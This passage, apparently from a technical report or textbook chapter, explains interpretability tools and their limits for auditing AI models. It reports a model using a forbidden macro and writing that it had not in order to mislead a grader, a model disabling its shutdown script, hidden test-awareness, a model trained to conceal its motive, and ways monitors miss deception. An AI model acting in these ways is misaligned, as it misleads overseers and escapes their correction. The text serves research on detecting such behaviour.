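The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Suppose λ is 0.1. A description with a total feature strength of 4 and an error of 0.6 has a loss of 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. A more accurate description with a total strength of 30 and an error of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.1, so training favours the first. The penalty pushes the network towards describing each activation with a few features, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can recognise.

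The features are numbered patterns without names. To name one, a person or a model reads the texts that activate it most strongly. If feature 4,017 responds to "obsolete", "superseded" and "last year's version", someone may label it "outdated material". If it is also active on "old_family_photos", the company has a possible explanation for the deletion. The label is still a guess based on the strongest examples, and the list of features is fixed once training ends. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that features can have unpredictable gaps in coverage, so the concept behind a deletion may have no feature.

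### Tracing and changing the computation

An attribution graph applies the idea of attribution inside the model. For one output, researchers estimate how strongly each active feature affected each later one. The contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* is roughly

*fᵢ* × (∂*fⱼ*/∂*fᵢ*),

the strength of the first feature multiplied by the rate at which the second responds to it. Drawing the largest contributions as arrows produces a diagram that runs from the words of the input to the output.

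Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to find out why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool had run, so the model had already worked out the answer. When it replied, it drew on both answers, but more strongly on its own, and the reply did not reveal this. However, the graph describes only one reply to one sum, and its arrows come from gradients, which only approximate the effect of a real change.

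Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe how its behavior changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. The storage company could run its agent on "old_family_photos" and on "family_photos", then copy the activations for the second name into the first run. If the agent then keeps the folder, the copied activations carried the difference that led to the deletion. In steering, researchers add or subtract a pattern they believe represents a concept, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

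Unlike a probe or a feature label, an intervention gives direct evidence of cause. However, it puts the model into a state that may never arise in use, and one successful patch does not rule out other computations that could lead to the same deletion.

### Turning activations into words

All these methods produce scores, features or diagrams that a person must interpret, but several newer tools produce words directly. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in 2026, shows which words an activation in a middle layer pushes the model towards. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes per small change in each input number. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, test a version that first groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary results,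 it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activation, such as whether that model represents its situation as a test. Researchers train it on activations for which they already know the answers. Its performance tends to depend on how the question is worded. Small wording changes shifted the scores of oracles trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request for help with bypassing electronic locks, produced a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names.

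Natural language autoencoders do without the question. They use three copies of the same language model:

1. The target is the model under study. Researchers run it on some text and record one activation, *h*, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives *h* in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description, *z*, of fewer than 500 tokens.
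3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads *z* without seeing *h* and produces a rebuilt activation, *ĥ*.

Training changes the verbaliser and the reconstructor to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to good reconstructions. The rationale is that a description can help rebuild an activation only if it contains information about that activation.

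Untrained copies fail, because a model that has never met an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of ordinary text, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They measured progress by the share of variance explained,

1 − (reconstruction error)/(error from always guessing the average activation),

which is 0 for a description that tells the reconstructor nothing and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

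Descriptions of a model's internal computation are most convincing when someone can check them afterwards. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user had mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data.

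The researchers also tested a description by editing it. When they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the description suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version and steered the model by the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and most of the new lines ended in "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled, but it shows that the description contained information the model was using.

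In another case, from a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway, and added a line to its script saying it had not. Its output contained no reasoning about this, so a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would have missed it. The descriptions, however, referred to a grader and to the added line as a way to mislead the grader.

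### Why a good reconstruction can come with false text

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, whether or not the description is true. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "dog" and "cat", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction error would be the same, but every sentence about a cat would be false. Any other reversible change to the text would also leave the error unchanged if the reconstructor learned to undo it. In principle, the two copies could even learn a code that no person can read.

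Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text. They attribute this largely to the summaries they used at the start and to a penalty that keeps the verbaliser close to its starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

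Plain-language descriptions can contain false details. One description for the couplet about the rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which did not appear in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False details were usually related to the topic, and statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. A wrong detail on the right theme may still help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation.

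The share of false statements in the descriptions stayed roughly level during training while reconstruction improved, which suggests that better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful. When the researchers deleted individual statements, removing true ones harmed reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any given statement was true.

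These checks all cover statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the original text. Assessors mostly care about statements about what the model was thinking, and they have nothing to compare those with. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, does not call even an implausible description false. If the text is a recipe and the description is about dogs, the model probably wasn't computing anything about dogs, but nobody can rule it out. An assessor therefore can't assume that statements about motives have the same error rate as statements about the input. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may infer a likely motive that the activation does not contain.

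Omissions are a separate problem. A reconstruction that explains 70% of the variance misses the other 30%, which could include the one fact that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a planted trigger cannot describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it.

The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to statements that recur over neighbouring words, and look for confirmation by other methods. In the rigged calculator case, the descriptions suggested that the model relied on its own earlier answer, and the attribution graph later confirmed this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote the conflicting answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

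Cost limits how widely a developer can use the method. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens. If the file agent's sessions averaged 2,000 tokens, describing every activation at a single layer would take

1,000,000 × 2,000 × 500 = 10¹² tokens,

or a trillion tokens a day. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face breach ran to millions. A developer can use it to examine selected moments, but needs something cheaper, such as a probe, to watch everything.

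### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Detecting evaluation awareness is a natural use for a tool of this kind, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of tests of whether Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. The model did not mention a test in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

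Each percentage is the share of transcripts in which a grader found evaluation awareness in at least one of 50 descriptions. To get these descriptions, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the verbaliser describe the activation at each one. Two of the researchers scored 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

The rule makes the result sensitive to small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.35% of descriptions, the share of transcripts with at least one false flag would be

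1 − (1 − 0.0035)⁵⁰ ≈ 16%.

The low figure for real conversations is evidence against errors on that scale, since the same errors should have appeared there too. But it does not rule out errors that happen mainly on text that looks like a test. The researchers therefore had to design the grader carefully, so that it would not count a description that merely mentioned an exam-question format.

They also changed how test-like a situation seemed and checked whether the measurement changed with it. Adding the model's internal pattern for being tested raised the measurement, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. Rewriting prompts to sound like real requests lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven sets of tests where they tried this, although some differences were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that the measurement rises and falls with the model's suspicion. The measurement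 does not show how strong the suspicion is, so 26% does not mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

The measurement can also be too low. On a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the descriptions indicated. These mentions were short parts of long responses, so a sample of 50 random tokens usually missed them. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a mention did not reveal the awareness. The method can therefore also miss awareness that the model never writes down.

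### Auditing games

Researchers need a model whose flaw they know to learn how often a method finds a hidden flaw. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret motive, and another team or an AI agent tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what its builders had done, and three found the motive. The fourth team could only talk to the model and had no access to its parameters or training data.

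The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its motive was to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its builders first trained it on invented documents about a made-up University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The builders then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find the motive that connects these behaviors, so noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough.

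In a later version by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents replaced the human teams. They could win using a sparse autoencoder, but only if the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents. The autoencoder may have mainly helped them search for incriminating documents. A developer who already knows which documents caused a problem hardly needs such a search.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on general text and gave the auditing agent no access to the target's training data. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without it succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder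 could produce a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for the idea that linked the symptoms.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers studied. Tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual preferences but not the motive. The researchers chose an earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant feature there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that guidance.

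A 12% success rate is less useful with a real model than in the game, where a grader knows the answer and can pick out the correct report. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. But a developer with a real model would have 20 reports, most of them wrong or incomplete, and no known answer to check them against.

A report that finds nothing changes little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden motive of this kind, and that an audit would find it 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance is still

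(0.1 × 0.85)/(0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 8.6%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

### What a planted flaw can stand for

Planted flaws are useful because researchers know when an auditor is right. They can compare tools on the same target, as in the comparison of win rates of 12–15% and less than 3%, and discard those that do not help. The win rates apply only to that target, so a developer cannot use them to estimate how many real flaws an audit would miss.

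The model in the game was trained on documents that described and named its flaw. Some of the descriptions that revealed the motive named the Oxford study. An accidental flaw has no such documents, and the model may not represent it as a single concept. The auditors also knew there was something to find. The game may be harder than a real audit in one respect, because the builders had trained the model to conceal its motive.

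*A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, praises the game by Marks and colleagues as a test of whether researchers can understand what goes on inside a model. It also warns that models built for experiments can differ so much from frontier models that researchers end up studying quirks that do not generalise.

Auditing that catches a planted flaw can still miss a real one, as two cases at Anthropic show. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release auditing could catch a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. Later that year, it investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its released models. It found that its auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests aimed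 at the same behaviour, including a security challenge that has no permitted solution. The incidents may have had several causes acting together, unlike an auditing game in which one planted motive is the only right answer.

### How much to expect of interpretability

In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an ambitious goal, the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Such a scan could find problems that nobody had thought to test for. It could also provide an independent check after a developer had trained a model to behave well. According to the Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's target for 2027 is to be able to "reliably detect most model problems".

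By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up on the most ambitious attempts to explain a model's internal computation. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* explains that the team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations from a few features. Nobody could tell how much a given improvement in that measure mattered, and results on practical tasks were disappointing. The team had expected detectors built from sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to remove knowledge from models also gave poor results.

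The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for. For a known problem, it recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering did better than more complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 case. Another of the team's cases needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like resistance. Its written reasoning suggested that it could not reconcile finishing its task with shutting down. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

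Some readers of the post objected that work aimed at a planned result tends to crowd out the curiosity that leads to major discoveries. The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to continue with more ambitious work. Nanda was more pessimistic in a podcast interview with Wiblin, who reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking.

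Goodfire argues that researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry notes that the company bases this claim on preliminary audits, and that its one graph of a trillion-parameter model covers a hand-picked part of that model. Even labeling every unit would not be enough to predict what the units do together in a long session.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving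 problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is the number of real incidents that need explaining.

Lindsey argues that as models' written reasoning becomes less dependable, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. Until that work is finished, a developer can treat an alarm from such a monitor as a reason to investigate, but the lack of an alarm is not enough to justify releasing a model.

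## Checking whether an explanation is correct and complete

Suppose the storage company's investigators conclude from the "outdated material" feature that the agent deleted "old_family_photos" because it deletes anything that looks out of date. The company wants to use this explanation to identify other folders at risk, and later to show that a fix has worked. The explanation is plausible, but the company has no evidence yet that it is correct. Several checks can provide that evidence, and an assessor can ask for the results.

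### Trying the method on a random network

One easy check is to apply the same method to a network with random parameters. If the resulting explanation is equally good, the method isn't picking up what the original model learned in training.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check for image classifiers. They randomised a classifier's parameters layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared its saliency maps before and after. The maps from two well-known methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers they randomised, while maps from the plain gradient changed. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any model, produced very similar pictures to the two methods that failed. A convincing outline of a bird in a saliency map can therefore come from the photograph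 rather than the classifier.

The result of the check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images. A company therefore has to run the check on its own task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of noise give about 50 false positives. The paper collects similar findings from AI research, where attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even methods based on interventions have produced explanations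 of random networks.

It also proposes a formal test. Researchers apply the method to the trained model and to *B* random versions of it, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well)/(*B* + 1).

With 20 random versions, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 5%, so the test need not take much compute. The researchers tried it with 100 random versions of BERT. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes that identified parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers.

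A probe can predict sentiment well even from random networks because they still give each word its own pattern of numbers, which later layers scramble but don't erase. The probe can learn which patterns go with praise. The trained BERT may well contain information about sentiment, but a successful probe does not show that the model computed the sentiment. Evidence for that has to come from how much better the probe does on the trained model than on the random ones.

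Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model described each feature in words, and a classifier used the description to pick out the text that activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. But features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in trained models became less tied to particular words in the later layers. The storage company's feature is therefore more likely to reflect something the agent learned if it responds to "superseded" and "last year's version" as well as "old", since a random network could have produced a feature that responds only to "old".

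Researchers can also randomise part of the tool. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which one half, such as the table of feature patterns, keeps its random starting values. When researchers used five features at a time to detect a concept, these versions scored only 3–8% lower. High scores on such measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the patterns the model uses.

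### Several explanations that fit equally well

A method can pass the random-network check and still leave several incompatible explanations standing. The function XOR, or "exclusive or", is a small example. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One circuit computes it as

(A or B) and not (A and B),

and another as

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Result of either circuit |
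|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuits give the same result for every input, so testing outputs cannot show which one a network uses. Their intermediate values differ, most clearly in the last row, so one might expect the network's activations to show which circuit it uses.

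Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that a network's behaviour often does not have a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 parts that could compute XOR on their own. Each part had on average about 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate formulas and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions as each formula predicted. Both formulas fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

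Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training networks on more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, which is mildly encouraging for models that do many things. All these networks were tiny, and nobody can search a frontier model exhaustively, so we don't know how far the problem extends to such models.

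Whether an explanation has to be unique is also debatable. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. The storage company could accept this view for two explanations that agree about every folder, but not for two that agree only about the folders it has tried.

### Attribution scores that cannot separate two models

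For attribution scores, the problem has a mathematical proof. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores for all parts of an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for a chosen baseline, such as a blank input.
- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each part, then each part's score depends only on its own effect.

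Both properties sound desirable, and two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have them.

Suppose two agents decide whether to delete a folder from its age alone. The cautious agent deletes with probability 0.1 at any age. The risky agent does the same up to three and a half years, but beyond that it deletes with probability 0.9. The company asks how much age matters for a three-year-old folder, using a new folder as the baseline. Completeness fixes the score for both agents at

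0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

Age can matter despite a score of zero, because the risky agent will probably delete the folder in six months.

The theorem generalises this example. A user wants to decide from the score alone which of two behaviours a model shows near a given input. Let *s* be the user's worst-case chance of being right about models with one behaviour, and *t* the worst-case chance for models with the other. Then, for any way of using the score,

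*s* + *t* ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in this sense the score is no better than guessing. The theorem requires that the input can vary over a range, that the baseline includes examples outside the range of interest, and that the family of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of ordinary size meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and the scores are reliable for linear models.

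Because a worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on real data. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. The storage company, for example, could make copies of the folder with different dates and see which ones the agent deletes.

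### Predicting new cases

The same approach works for any explanation that makes predictions. The investigators think the agent reacts to signs that material is outdated, but it might only be reacting to the letters "old". Both explanations fit the agent's behavior with the folder that started the investigation, but they predict different behavior with some other folders.

| Case | If the agent reacts to the letters "old" | If it reacts to signs of outdated material |
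|---|---|---|
| old_family_photos | Deletes | Deletes |
| gold_prices | Deletes | Keeps |
| superseded_contracts | Keeps | Deletes |
| old_family_photos, with the "outdated material" feature suppressed | Deletes | Keeps |

The company should write these predictions down before it runs the cases, because it is easy to fit an explanation to results afterwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the model and scores it by its average error over a declared set of questions. The score depends heavily on which questions are chosen. If the agent deletes a folder in one session in 1,000, an explanation that always predicts no deletion is right in 99.9% of sessions. The company therefore needs separate scores for sessions with and without deletions.

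Asking what explanations predict about interventions can distinguish between ones that fit ordinary inputs equally well. The paper gives an example with two internal units, A and B, which both switch on for the same inputs, and either is enough to produce the output. Suppose the file agent has two such units, which switch on when a folder looks outdated. A common check is to switch off everything an explanation leaves out and see whether the behaviour remains. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" both pass this check. But if the researchers switch A on by hand for a recent folder, the agent deletes it, which "only B matters" did not predict. Switching B on by hand rules out "only A matters" in the same way, leaving the correct explanation, that either unit is enough.

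A company that believed only A mattered might try to fix the agent by removing A, and the agent would keep deleting folders through B. In this example the researchers know which interventions to try. But in a large model, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and finding an intervention that reveals it is an unsolved problem.

### What the explanation leaves out

An explanation can pass all these checks and still cover only part of the computation. For a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction error measures the part left out. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that they could predict about half of this error from the original activation with a linear formula, so it is not just random noise. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages of text as smaller ones, so increasing an autoencoder's size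 may not remove these errors.

The headline figure can hide how large the error is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. Almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduced nearly perfectly. The paper calls the variance in all other directions content. If the dominant direction holds a share *w* of the variance and almost none of the error, then

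unexplained share of content ≈ unexplained share of the total/(1 − *w*).

For this model, the content made up about 1/890 of the total (1 − *w*), so an error of roughly 0.037% of the total was 33% of the content. Across the models in the study, standard autoencoders left 12–33% of the content unexplained. A modification proposed in the paper cut this error by about a third for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models.

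A rare, harmful mechanism could easily lie in the unexplained part, because training an autoencoder reduces the average error. Suppose one pattern has a squared size of 1 and appears in one activation in a million, so leaving it out adds 0.000001 to the average squared error. Another pattern has a squared size of 0.1 but appears in one activation in 100, so leaving it out adds 0.001, a thousand times as much. An autoencoder with room for only one of them will learn the common pattern, even if the rare one makes the agent delete everything.

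A partial check is to run the agent with the autoencoder's reconstructed activations in place of the originals. If the agent then stops deleting "old_family_photos", something needed for the deletion was in what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Researchers use this substitution to measure how much an autoencoder damages a model's general performance, but an average over ordinary text would not show the loss of a mechanism that acts once in a million sessions. The company has to make the substitution in sessions where the failure occurs, so it can't check for failures it has never seen.

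### Finding no deception

A model may be deceptive even if a search for deception finds nothing. In May 2025, Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability will probably never rule out this possibility.

Nanda was responding to an argument he had once accepted, that interpretability should be the reliable way to detect deception because a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its testers hope to see, while its internal computation should be much harder to fake. Amodei expressed a similar hope about misuse, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks. Nanda replied that this reasoning gives too little weight to the weaknesses of interpretability compared with those of tests. Interpretability tools also make errors, and models store many concepts in overlapping patterns. More generally,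 he doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations.

It is particularly hard to show that a model contains no deception. Nanda asks whether an investigator would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. One reader suggested running only the 99.9% that people understand and discarding the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. A feature's label may also be wrong, so the part people think they understand could still contain the deception.

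Nanda was not very confident in his forecast, which concerned research by people. He wrote that he could not predict what large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve.

Measuring how well a deception detector works requires examples of real deception, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not have enough of them. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, which is difficult to determine.

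A deceptive result can come from a simple reflex rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues describe a model that was rewarded in training for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may only have learned to write more harshly about some nationalities.

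Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. The model may then be role-playing, with no intention of misleading anyone.

A prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may still be sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties and find them useful but insufficient. For example, researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false, without considering its intentions, but they still have to establish what it believes. They can take labels from the model's written reasoning, which Smith and colleagues considered sound for the models of November 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. Models trained to deceive raise the same questions about belief and motive. A detector built on simple cases may also work on complex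 ones, but confirming that would still require complex examples.

### Searching a million transcripts

Even a detector with known error rates can be hard to use when deception is rare. Suppose a developer runs one on a million transcripts, ten of which are deceptive. It catches 95% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 9.5 deceptive transcripts and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged transcripts will be deceptive.

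| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deceptive transcripts | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 999,990 honest transcripts | About 10,000 | About 990,000 |

The detector catches nine or ten of the deceptive transcripts, but only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking them all takes almost 1,700 hours. Accuracy is misleading here, since a detector that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 99.999% of the transcripts.

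A second detector with the same error rates could check every alarm. If their errors were independent, about 100 false alarms would remain, along with nine of the deceptive transcripts. But if both react to innocent text about deception, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

About one in two million of the transcripts the detector cleared is deceptive, compared with one in 100,000 of all transcripts before the search. If the detector's misses are independent, there is still a 40% chance that it missed at least one of the ten deceptive transcripts, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.40. If all ten use the same unfamiliar form of deception, it may have missed them all.

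The 95% figure would itself be hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of deceptive transcripts, a developer needs 59 genuine examples, and the detector has to catch them all. The result would apply only to the kind of deception in those examples. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reader mentioned probes that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

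### Evidence that fails differently from tests

Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. He argues that even unreliable evidence from inside a model can be useful if it fails in different cases from tests of the model's outputs. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

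Suppose tests miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and an internal audit misses it 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, both miss it in

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10% of cases, so a poor audit halves the risk that remains after testing. If the audit fails in every case where the tests fail, the risk stays at 20%.

One of Nanda's readers went further, arguing that evidence from inside the models is necessary when tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. That evidence might still not be sufficient, since a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the parameters.

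How likely an audit of a model's activations is to miss the same problem as the behavioural tests depends on why the tests missed it. If the model behaved well because it recognised a test, its activations may show this, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the tests never included the condition that triggers the harm, an audit that records activations during those tests will probably miss the harm too. For example, a probe cannot detect the file agent's decision to delete files from a full account if every account in the tests is nearly empty.

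## Proving properties of a model or of its outputs

A proof could cover the full accounts that the tests left out. It would cover even an undetectable backdoor if its stated set of inputs included those that carry the secret trigger. To get such a proof, the storage company would need a method that works on a network as large as its agent's and a precise statement of what the agent must not do.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

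Formal verification checks whether a neural network with fixed parameters produces outputs with a given property for every input in a specified set. A program called a verifier searches the set for a counterexample, which is an input whose output violates the property. The verifier finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be any number from 0 to 1. Its output is

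*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁),

where ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), the rule that a typical unit follows. When both inputs are 0 or 1, this network computes XOR. Suppose the property to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A million random tests would find no violation, but they would leave infinitely many inputs untried.

The quickest method tracks the range of each number through the network. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. So does the second unit's, which means *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove that *y* stays below 1.5, because it allows both units to reach 1 at once. In fact, the first unit reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1.

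Splitting the inputs into two cases gives the exact answer:

- If *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the second unit outputs 0, so *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1.
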